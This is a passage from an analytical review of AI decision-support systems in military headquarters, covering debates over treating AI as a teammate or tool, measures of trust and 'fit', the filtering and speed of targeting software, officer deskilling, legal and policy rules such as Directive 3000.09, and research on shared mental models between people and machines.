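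In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman accepts this finding but not the conclusion that designers should make machines human-like. He calls that step "Nass's fallacy", because a different design might have worked better. He also quotes a later paper in which Nass and Victoria Groom wrote that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it can't. In a headquarters, staff could rely too heavily on a machine at first, then underuse it after its first unexpected failure.

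Shneiderman gives the example of a rescue robot whose designers had it text operators descriptions of its camera images. The operators would have learned more, and faster, from the video itself. He thinks the idea of the robot as a teammate encouraged the designers to imitate a person instead of using what the machine does well. He prefers the terms "supertools" and "tele-bots" for machines such as the surgical robot that a surgeon steers from a console.

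Shneiderman's other main objection is that computers are not legally or morally accountable. He thinks this matters especially in armed forces, which take the chain of command seriously. He approves of the US Air Force calling its vehicles "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" because the newer term makes clear that a pilot is responsible.

Evans, Robbins and Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), object that collaboration implies partners of similar status. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, but people always choose those goals, and their interests may differ from the user's. The paper is about the workplace, where the employer will usually own the AI "co-worker". The same point applies to a headquarters, where a contractor or a higher command may have decided what a system should optimise, and an officer who thinks of the system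 as a colleague may not ask who made that decision.

*Instrumental Robots* (2020) questions, on philosophical grounds, whether shared intention is needed at all. It considers a person who supervises a self-driving car. The car may be heading for a destination while the passenger simply intends to use it to get home, and the car does its job just as well without a shared intention. If so, theories of joint intention include conditions that many tasks don't require.

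Advocates of teaming reply that they never claimed equality. The National Academies committee wants a person in charge, and *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (2023), a literature review, found robotics research that uses the word "collaboration" whether the human is the robot's supervisor, subordinate or peer. Their more substantial reply is that calibrated trust is not enough. The committee points to conflicting results on whether calibration improves performance. If the officer and the aid are right and wrong in the same cases, it makes no difference which judgment the officer follows. An officer can also reasonably rely on an aid that is worse than they are at some task if this frees them for something more important.

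The tool view can accommodate these points, since it can account for the demands on the officer's attention and already depends on the 22 disagreements. Other parts of the reply are harder to accommodate. The National Academies committee notes that people may distrust even a system that performs well if it acts on broader information than they have and its goals therefore seem to conflict with theirs. The committee wants researchers to measure cooperation as well as acceptance of advice. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (2022) adds that a person and a system can each act correctly and still cause harm together if neither monitors the other. The missing airliner check was a fault of this kind. Even the grounding of the Royal Majesty can be interpreted in more than one way. Lee and See treat it as a case of too much trust, whereas *On Your Watch* uses it to ask how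 automated systems could become better team players.

Writers on military AI often combine the two views. Ryseff speaks of teams but wants humans to dominate them, and Christianson and colleagues call AI systems "teammates" while worrying mainly about miscalibrated trust. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and suggest the word "sidekick". They have a point about design, since both camps would want the air-defence display to read "civilian check not done". The word still matters if it changes what officers expect from a system or whom they hold responsible for its mistakes, and experiments can test both effects.

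### When there is no right answer to check against

The arithmetic works only if someone can eventually find out whether the advice was right. Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that this is possible for only part of a headquarters' work. Pfaff accepts that reliability is a sound basis for trusting software that identifies vehicles, because people can check its answers, at least in principle, and retrain it when it is wrong.

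Nobody can check plans or forecasts of enemy intent in advance, and Pfaff thinks that even the outcome may not show whether they were sound. A failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can bring closer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Nobody can fill in the four cells of the table above for 100 plans, because a staff carries out only one plan and never learns how the others would have gone.

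The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. A staff can't observe an enemy commander's intent, but it can check a forecast that a brigade will cross the river by Friday. If a system makes many such forecasts at 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them should come true. But one operation yields few forecasts. Out of 20, a system that is right 70 per cent of the time should get 14 right, and one that is right 55 per cent of the time should get 11, and luck can easily move either figure by two or three. The staff may also act on the forecast and block the crossing, which would make a good forecast look wrong.

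Pfaff takes a second argument against basing reliance on a system's reliability from John Zerilli and colleagues. People pay less attention to a system that seldom fails, and their own skills fade, so AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Whether it is depends on how often the system errs and how many of its errors people catch. Suppose a staff watches an aid that errs in 10 cases out of 100 and catches 6 of the errors, but stops watching an aid that errs in only 5. Four errors get through from the first aid and 5 from the second, so the more reliable aid does more harm. An aid that errs in 2 cases would still be safer than either, even with nobody watching, unless its errors were much worse.

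### Fit, and whether anyone can measure it

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes instead to judge the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures by how well it fits its environment. He compares it to an organism such as a mosquito, whose limited senses are good enough for the life it leads. Similarly, he thinks a headquarters needs an understanding that is good enough to act on and that improves faster than the enemy's.

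Pfaff illustrates this with a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. Software flags them because they are too widely spread for defence and too irregularly spread for attack. The staff suggest the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. The staff then adjust the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea, and revise their view as evidence arrives. Philosophers call this abduction, reasoning to the most plausible explanation available. Pfaff would judge the staff and the software together by how well they generate such explanations, test them and drop the bad ones.

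He divides fit into three kinds and proposes 13 metrics for them.

| Kind of fit | What it covers | Examples of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| **Representational** | Whether the system shows what matters, clearly and at a bearable cost | Fidelity, detection of anomalies, display of uncertainty |
| **Inferential** | Whether people and software together form plausible explanations | Plausibility, coherence, value as a guide to action |
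| **Output and adaptive** | Whether decisions are good and improve with feedback | Output quality, response to feedback, capacity to reassess |

Commanders and staffs would score all the metrics in each cycle of decisions and watch how the scores changed.

The representational metrics are the easiest to apply. For anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of flagged anomalies that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the system flags). But this score measures reliability, and it works because someone can find out which anomalies were real.

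The inferential metrics depend on judgement. To measure plausibility, people would score how well each hypothesis explains the evidence and how much of it the hypothesis ignores or contradicts. This could be useful because it makes a staff write down rival explanations, but it is weaker as a test because a staff that already believes an attractive explanation will probably score it highly.

The same problem affects what Pfaff calls cognitive resonance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. If a commander expects an attack in the north, a system that predicts one will score higher, and an enemy planning to attack in the south would want the commander to believe that prediction. Pfaff warns that trusting output because it matches experience can reinforce bias, but he still makes resonance a design standard.

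Pfaff concedes that output quality can be fully assessed only after the decision has been carried out. He defines a good-enough fit as one that is better than any competitor's. But a side can win through luck or because its enemy is weak, so his objection to judging plans by their results applies here too. He also acknowledges the question of whether a headquarters could ever know it had achieved a reliable fit, since its actions keep changing the environment.

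Fit is therefore partly measurable, but the parts easiest to measure are those that reliability already covers. Exercises could make more of it measurable. The opposing commander can reveal the plan afterwards, so the staff's reading of enemy intent can be checked. Organisers could run similar staffs with and without a system against the same opponents, and compare how soon each worked out the plan and how quickly each gave up a wrong idea. However, a real enemy may behave differently, and it would take many runs to separate the system's effect from differences between the staffs.

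Assessing the whole arrangement also makes responsibility harder to assign. If knowledge arises from people and software together, as Pfaff argues, it is less clear what any one commander knew. Pfaff leaves open whether to hold commanders to what they should have known or only to what they could have known. The first standard may discourage them from using systems they can't fully understand, while the second may let people excuse human failure by blaming an opaque machine.

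He also observes that these systems change what commanders and staffs pay attention to, and how they set priorities, before anyone considers a recommendation. A staff that rates its picture of the battlefield as clear and coherent may not know what the software left out.

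## The case that AI narrows command judgement before anyone decides

Before an officer sees a recommendation, the software has searched the images, dropped most of what it found and ranked the rest, and a superior has often decided how long the officer may take. Some critics of military AI therefore think that better teaming and calibration come too late. A staff could understand its system well and judge each recommendation soundly, yet still be choosing from a poor list in too little time. The critics' arguments concern what the software filters out, how fast it works, what it does to officers' skills, and how many targets it finds.

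### Options that never reach the commander

Eli Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights one building on a screen. The commander can approve or refuse a strike on it, but can't compare it with other possible targets, because the system has filtered them out.

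Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the alternatives. Training in scepticism may help with automation bias, but a sceptical commander who sees only one target still doesn't know what the alternatives were.

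Suppose a system picks ten vehicles out of several hundred on each of 100 occasions, and includes the most important one on 85. A commander who recognises that vehicle 95 per cent of the time when it is listed will find it on about 81 occasions. Perfect judgement would raise that only to 85. The 15 occasions when the system left the vehicle out do not fit any of the four outcomes of advice, because the commander had nothing to accept or reject. An auditor who examined only the lists would score the commander at 95 per cent.

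A ranking can also be wrong in ways that checking its entries would not reveal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a system that learns to rank easily confirmed, low-value targets above more valuable ones. Every entry on its list could still be a real target with the right label.

Enemies can learn what a filter drops. Talbert describes a training exercise in which a system watching a hotel's cameras lost a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system moved that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. Only after another sensor suggested that the person had left did an analyst rewind the footage, notice an uneven walk and find them. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not as proof. The analyst needed both the second sensor and stored footage that could be searched without the ranking.

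The best reply is that every staff filters what reaches the commander. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that software that only merges sensor data into one picture may still influence a decision, but that the same is true of any information a person receives. A chief of staff who brings the commander three courses of action has already discarded others. Analysts who have time to open only 30 of 100 images may miss more than software that scans them all. Critics therefore have to show that machine filtering is worse than human filtering, or harder to correct.

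When AI narrows the options, the result may well be harder to correct than when a staff does. A commander can ask the chief of staff what the staff rejected and why. Separate staffs also tend to overlook different things, while headquarters that use the same system may all miss the same ones. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture". It matters for a force that uses one system as widely as the US military uses Maven.

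Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a system must show rival hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He would also separate the person who finds a target from the one who authorises the strike, hide the system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and have the commander state a reason in one sentence. These extra checks apply to options already on the screen, and Talbert concedes that they can't fully prevent the trap. Showing more options could also make it harder for the commander to pick the right one. In the example above, a list of twenty might include the most important vehicle on 95 occasions, but if the longer list cut the commander's success rate from 95 to 80 per cent, they would find the vehicle on only 76 occasions instead of 81.

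### Less time for each target

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced shortages of time. Nuclear warning has an inherent shortage, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Faster detection should give leaders longer to think, but someone has to check the system's output, because even a very accurate system can raise a false alarm. Suppose leaders have 30 minutes and analysts without AI need ten to assess the launch, leaving 20 for the decision. If software needs two minutes and checking its output takes nine, the leaders have 19.

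Commanders create a shortage of review time when they expect people to keep pace with the software. For example, a review cell that checks targets one at a time might have eight hours a day, or 480 minutes, to divide among them.

| Targets per day | Minutes for each target | Cells needed to give each target two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 1 |
| 20 | 24 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 100 |

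If software raises output from 4 targets a day to 100, the headquarters needs 24 more cells to keep checking each target as thoroughly, or it has to accept shorter checks. With just under five minutes per target, an officer might confirm that the coordinates match the building but would have little time to look for evidence that the building is a clinic.

Amoroso and colleagues give several reasons why people in this position tend to approve. The recommendation is in plain view, while contrary evidence takes effort to find. An officer who overrides the system and is wrong is personally blamed, whereas one who follows it can blame the software. Superiors may also reward volume, as anonymous Israeli sources said of targeting in Gaza.

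Press reports from Gaza also described reviews lasting about 20 seconds, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think accounts of such hurried approval are probably wrong. A cell that spent 20 seconds on each of 100 targets would finish in about 33 minutes, so at that volume such short reviews would reflect orders or habit more than a lack of time.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to take precautions, including feasible steps to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification still has to meet this duty.

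A commander could instead spend the time that software saves on better review. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Some of the people freed could check targets.

Hepworth and colleagues question whether people should supervise each machine action. They regard "meaningful human control", a common standard in debates on autonomous weapons, as micromanagement suited to machines with little autonomy. They prefer "meaningful human command", which is closer to mission command and leaves more of the execution to the machine. Their approach is appealing for missile defence, where Talbert also accepts that machines may have to act faster than people. It is less convincing for a planned strike on a building, where someone still has to verify the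 target.

### Officers who stop assembling the picture

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat base their argument on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. In their reading, this ability is partly talent but grows through education, experience and practice in judging for oneself. Officers who habitually defer to software get less of that practice. They become less able to recognise a bad synthesis, which gives them more reason to defer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of such deskilling, which they think could weaken human oversight.

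A junior intelligence officer who plots reports on a map by hand works slowly but learns which sources repeat each other and what a sudden silence may mean. An officer who has only seen the finished map may not suspect that three enemy symbols all come from one intercepted radio call.

Loss of skill also limits what calibration can achieve. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles, the ceiling of 96 depended on the officer being right in 6 cases where the aid was wrong. If lack of practice reduces those 6 to 3, the ceiling falls to 93, however carefully the officer decides when to trust the aid.

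Such a loss could stay hidden for years, because many of today's senior officers learned to build a picture of the situation before the software arrived. The extent of the loss so far is unclear. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills".

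Some skills are worth giving up. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck safely, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely.

But unlike the flight computer during a launch, the staff may well face an enemy who is trying to deceive them. The Navy also tells its pilots to monitor the launch closely, which they can do only if they know what a normal launch is like. The corresponding skill for a staff is challenging the picture. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers explain their reasoning in writing, practise contesting each other's conclusions, and keep a way of working without the software. This training would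 take some of the time the software saves.

### More lawful targets and less restraint

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry about the effects of software that works well. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) doubts the common assumption that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, and an experiment he helped to run found no automation bias. He thinks the number of lawful targets that AI can produce is a more serious danger.

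International humanitarian law doesn't oblige an armed force to attack every lawful target. Forces have left many targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. To illustrate how AI changes this, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. When finding targets no longer limits the use of force, more depends on moral and practical restraint, which he expects to be weak where the two sides are deeply hostile.

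The rule of proportionality, the law's main limit on incidental harm, does not limit the total number of civilian deaths. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and commanders apply it attack by attack. Suppose every strike passes the test and, on average, one civilian dies for every two strikes. A hundred strikes would then kill 50 civilians, and 18,250 strikes, or 50 a day for a year, would kill 9,125, without a single unlawful decision. The commander's task changes as well. When a staff gets 50 new targets a day instead of two a week, it may stop asking which are worth attacking and start asking for a reason to leave one alone.

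Forces still need aircraft and munitions to strike the targets they find, so attacks need not grow as fast as the target list. Shereshevsky also accepts that AI may help forces tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. He describes the argument as theoretical, and leaves open whether a state fighting a bitter urban war would cause less destruction without these systems or would still attack as widely as its human analysts allowed.

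He and Shany have considered making proportionality stricter for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. States would then have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

### Procedures are command decisions too

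People decide how many options a system displays, how long reviewers get, what officers practise and how many targets a force attacks. Kahn and colleagues stress this in reply to fears about automation bias. They argue that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior leaders, not operator bias. Institutions can change such procedures. Kahn agrees with critics that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but she thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to do better because they control their users through testing, doctrine and training.

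Talbert largely agrees, and calls the triage trap an institutional problem, not a software problem. The main disagreement is whether institutions will accept slower decisions when they expect rivals to speed up. Amoroso and colleagues think the fear of falling behind is already influencing the major powers. In January the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), announced a project to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Even if senior leaders chose the procedure, the commander who uses the system may not know what it excludes. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such procedures in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

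Rejecting the machine's output does not guarantee sound judgement either. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one of their own. Analysts working without machines are slower, so reports go out of date while they read them, and they miss things when tired. A fair test would compare the omissions and wrongful strikes of staffs with and without the software.

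### What the rules cover

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomy and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software has escaped scrutiny because policymakers assume that human judgement is safe as long as a person authorises the attack. They want the directive to require a named, accountable person for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets, careful human review of every such target, and a legal review of the system. The existing legal duty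 to verify targets still applies to the use of such software, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines how that duty applies at each stage.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the 2023 version that summer. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

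CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that software that merges sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which could bring some decision-support systems under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest tightening of the existing terms. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress fear the rewrite will weaken human involvement.

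Congress may legislate as well. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a register of failures and near misses. The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate's provisions would become law. The previous year's defence act already requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the legal research group LawAI.

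The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies more widely, to military AI in general. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. Under its clause on automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, and to reduce the risk of that bias. The clause appears unchanged in 2026. Good training could teach officers what a system tends to leave out. But the clause does not require systems to show alternatives, and it sets no minimum review time or limit on the number of targets.

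United Nations talks have focused on autonomous weapons, although a draft text from May 2025 also mentions automation bias. Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to extend the debate to software that helps people choose targets.

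## Do shared mental models work between people and machines?

Psychologists have often tested whether a shared mental model helps people work together. Fewer experiments have tested this in teams of people and machines, and they usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of any gain comes from the shared mental model.

### Evidence from human teams

Mathieu and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions together in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely concepts about the task and the team were related to one another. A network algorithm then measured how similar the two students' ratings were.

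Pairs of students with more similar mental models, whether of the task or of the team, later worked together better and performed better. Teamwork fully accounted for the link between similarity and performance, so similar models seemed to help only by improving coordination. That could limit the benefit in a human-machine team. An officer who understands a system better can change how they work with it, but the system won't adjust to the officer unless its designers built it to.

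The link was probably modest. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) lists a single study of 56 teams, very likely this one, with a correlation of 0.17 between shared models and teamwork. With a correlation that size, about 55 of every 100 teams with above-average sharing would also show above-average teamwork, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

The same two psychologists combined 231 correlations from 65 studies in a larger review, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010). They covered both similar or accurate mental models and complementary knowledge, where members know different things and know who knows what. Together, these had a correlation of 0.38 with performance across 3,512 teams, after correcting for measurement error. By the same calculation as before, about 62 of every 100 teams with above-average shared knowledge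 would perform above average.

The correlation varied widely, probably falling between 0.17 and 0.59 in most settings. It was higher when someone rated the team's performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure such as the number of targets destroyed (0.31). Raters may have given credit to teams that visibly worked well together. The link also depended on the kind of team and the kind of knowledge, as these correlations with performance show.

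| Type of team | Similar or accurate models | Complementary knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Action teams, such as combat crews** | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| **Decision-making teams, such as joint planners** | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **Project teams, such as engineers** | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The figures for action teams don't fit the theory well, even though Navy researchers developed it for crews with seconds to act. In action teams, similar models were linked to smoother teamwork (0.33, against 0.15 in decision-making teams) but only weakly to results. Knowing who knows what was linked much more strongly to results. This fits the view of Stout and colleagues that compatible knowledge matters more than overlapping knowledge. But the comparison is imperfect because studies of complementary knowledge tended to use different measures, samples and settings.

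If the pattern holds, it is encouraging for human-machine teams. An officer and an image classifier will never process information in the same way, but the officer can learn what the classifier can identify and what other team members must handle.

The review covers accuracy in less detail. Lim and Klein (2006) noted that few studies had tested whether similar models help only when they are also accurate. By 2010, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus could compare accuracy with similarity, and they found that the two were about equally linked to performance (0.35 for accuracy and 0.31 for similarity in studies that measured how people organised their knowledge).

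### What the correlations leave open

A team may perform well because its members have compatible models. A team that performs well may also stay together longer, which gives its members more time to develop compatible models. Able people or a good leader could produce both the compatible models and the good results. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus say they did not address causation, and they think knowledge and teamwork probably strengthen each other.

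About a third of the correlations with performance came from experiments, and these were as strong as the rest (0.35 and 0.36). This is weaker evidence of causation than it seems, because a researcher may randomly assign teams to different kinds of training or workload and then only measure the models that result. Within each group, abler teams could still have both better models and better scores. To show that the model itself affects performance, a researcher has to change it and keep everything else the same. The early attempt to give student teams shared models produced no gain, which shows how hard it is to change a model at all.

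Results also depend on how shared models are measured. In their smaller review, of 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus compared the correlation between shared models and teamwork under each method. It was 0.27 when people rated how closely concepts were related, 0.17 when they sorted cards or arranged concepts on a map, and −0.05 when they filled in questionnaires or rating scales. Questionnaires record how much people know or believe but not how they organise it, and coordination seems to be linked to the organisation. Shared models correlated positively with performance under every method.

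This matters for mixed teams because questionnaires are the easiest method to use with them. People's own ratings of shared understanding, which Hanna and Richards used, are a poor substitute for checking what the person and the machine each predicted would happen.

### Experiments on mixed teams

*Let's Think Together!* compares three-member teams with zero, one or two AI members. The teams worked in NeoCITIES, an emergency response simulation, where they had to coordinate and share scarce resources within a time limit. Including all-human teams was a strength because it let the researchers see what changed when a machine replaced a person.

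In every kind of team, members built up shared knowledge over repeated rounds in much the same way, and communication sped this up. Mixed teams benefited particularly from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly. In a headquarters, stating a goal explicitly would mean telling a planning system "the bridge must stay usable next week" instead of relying on it to infer this from earlier orders.

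However, people trusted their AI teammates less than human ones and felt that the team had less shared understanding. The similarity of team members' mental models was also inconsistent in mixed teams. These results don't show that people trusted the AI too little, because that depends on how good its decisions were. The experiment varied who was on the team, not what members knew about each other, so it can't show whether better shared models would have improved the mixed teams' results.

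People and machines can become more alike in ways that harm their teamwork. In the drone crews that the National Academies committee describes, people gradually picked up the habits of an artificial teammate that had failed to anticipate their needs, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. But when the artificial teammate modelled good coordination, it subtly coached the people around it. This kind of coaching also improved teamwork in practice sessions for hospital resuscitation teams.

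Engineers have had clearer success with simulated teams. The robots in Gervits's 2020 experiment benefited from an explicit shared model, though they shared it only with each other. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report that a shared model raised mission success by 25 per cent in simulated surveillance by ground robots, an AI agent and an analyst, but the analyst was simulated too. Software that stands in for a person will process every message and update its model as programmed, but a tired officer may not.

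Other researchers have studied the person's model of the machine. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that people can make better decisions when they understand an AI system's reasoning. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, write that explanations can help people learn how a system behaves and where it errs, but that the learning is often one-way because the system keeps no model of the person. Better decisions that come from understanding the system therefore support the view of AI as a tool as much as the view of AI as a teammate.

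Poelitz and colleagues also connect missing common ground to a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, most clearly in decision tasks. A lack of mutual understanding could be the reason, but so could difficulty spotting wrong advice. The officer and the aid scored 88.4 together, when the aid alone would have scored 90, because the officer couldn't tell well enough which advice was wrong, not because of any misunderstanding about the task.

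AI can also help people understand each other. Lindley and colleagues describe XSynth, a 2026 system that draws each person's view of a project as a network of ideas and then merges the networks. Members of ten design teams felt they shared more understanding after using it. A planning staff might benefit similarly from software that shows where the intelligence and logistics officers disagree, and the software would not have to be a member of the team.

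### Measuring the machine's half

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. Andrews and colleagues explain that researchers must infer it from people's behaviour or from what people report about their own thinking. But behaviour also reflects stress, fatigue and workload, and people are unreliable judges of how they think. Even a good study therefore yields only the researcher's model of how the user understands the system.

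Researchers can also only measure what they think to ask about. Questions about the threat criteria, for example, would not have revealed the air-defence officer's mistaken belief about airliners. Asking a question can also change the answer. Andrews and colleagues suggest that asking an operator how trustworthy an AI system is may make the operator more sceptical.

Researchers study mental models in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a 2027 workshop, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list interviews, drawings, card sorting, thinking aloud and tests of how well people predict what a system will do, each based on a different idea of what a mental model is. They expect AI agents to make the problem worse, because agents are opaque, adapt to their users and act across many files and applications. For example, a programmer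 who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read certain files may let it send sensitive data to an outside company.

It is also difficult to measure the machine's half of a shared mental model. In an older rule-based program, a researcher can sometimes read the stored facts about the task and the team. An image classifier has nothing like a person's ratings of how closely concepts are related. A language model will produce such ratings on request, but they may change from one request to the next and may not match how the model later behaves. A score based on how similar these ratings are to an officer's could therefore fail to predict how the two will work together.

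Testing what each side expects the other to do is more promising. Lindley and colleagues separate people's mental models from machine representations, and both from compatible action, which researchers can observe. In 2021, Seo and colleagues used a statistical method to detect mismatched expectations from the actions of simulated healthcare teams. The method needed a detailed specification of the task and of how each teammate would behave, which few headquarters could supply.

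A prediction test also needs well-chosen cases. Suppose a system flags 80 of every 100 aircraft. An officer who always predicts a flag will score 80 per cent without understanding how the system works. A better test would include cases where a natural assumption leads to the wrong prediction, such as an airliner on a course that looks like an attack. Testing the machine's half of the shared model means measuring how often the system correctly infers what the officer has noticed or predicts what the officer will do next. Many systems do neither, so they can't be tested this way.

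### Predictability, updates and repeated questions

Teaming should make a machine's behaviour easier to anticipate, but an update can undo what a person has learned. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images, 20 of them foggy, and makes ten errors, all in fog. An officer who has learned this checks the 20 foggy images and catches every error. An update then cuts the errors to six, two in fog and four in clear weather. If the officer still checks only the foggy images, four errors now get through where none did before, even though the classifier itself makes fewer.

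The officer no longer looks at clear images, so their own checks will never reveal the new errors. Even if they start checking some, only one clear image in 20 is wrong, so they would need to check about 14 to have a better than even chance of finding an error, and about 59 to have a 95 per cent chance. An officer who did not know where the old version failed might have spread their checks more evenly and noticed sooner. Accurate knowledge of a system therefore carries a risk, which is greater when the system changes more often. Developers could reduce it by telling users which kinds of cases the new version handles differently, and not only that its overall accuracy has risen.

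Language models can be hard to predict even when they haven't been updated, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model is given the same military scenario many times and recommends a flank attack in 70 per cent of its answers and a frontal attack in the rest. If two staff sections each ask once, they will get conflicting recommendations 42 per cent of the time. Neither section can tell from its single answer that the model might have recommended something else.

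Asking the model the same question ten times and showing the staff every answer would reveal how much the answers vary. That would give the staff a rough sign of when to be careful, although a model can also recommend a bad plan consistently. A fuller test would repeat the same scenario, then reword it without altering the facts, then change one fact that ought to matter, such as whether a bridge is usable. A predictable model's recommendation would stay the same after the rewording but take account of the bridge being down.

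A staff wants to be able to anticipate its own planning system, but predictability can also help an enemy. Many armed forces can buy or download the same commercial models. An enemy who knows which model a headquarters uses, and can guess what the staff has entered, could run the scenario too and prepare for the most common answer.

### Language models and common ground

Common ground is what people in a conversation both know, and know that they share. People maintain it by asking which road the speaker means, repeating an order back or correcting a wrong guess. In a 2024 study that Lindley and colleagues cite, Shaikh and colleagues had language models generate turns in conversations and found that the models did less of this than people. The models seemed to respond as if common ground already existed. If an officer tells such a model to move the reserve behind the northern brigade, and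 there are two reserves, it may write a fluent order for the wrong one.

Poelitz and colleagues tested how far people and a language model could build common ground while solving puzzles. They recruited 40 people online and paired each with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One partner, the helper, saw a pattern of four tiles and described it in text messages. The other, the worker, tried to rebuild the pattern by choosing from 24 tiles, many of them similar. The model was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that reused the same tiles, so the partners had a chance to settle on short names for them.

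In half the pairs, the helper also received pictures of the worker's progress. These pairs rebuilt the pattern correctly much more often. But accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without the pictures. The researchers had expected practice to reduce errors, based on earlier studies of two people doing such tasks.

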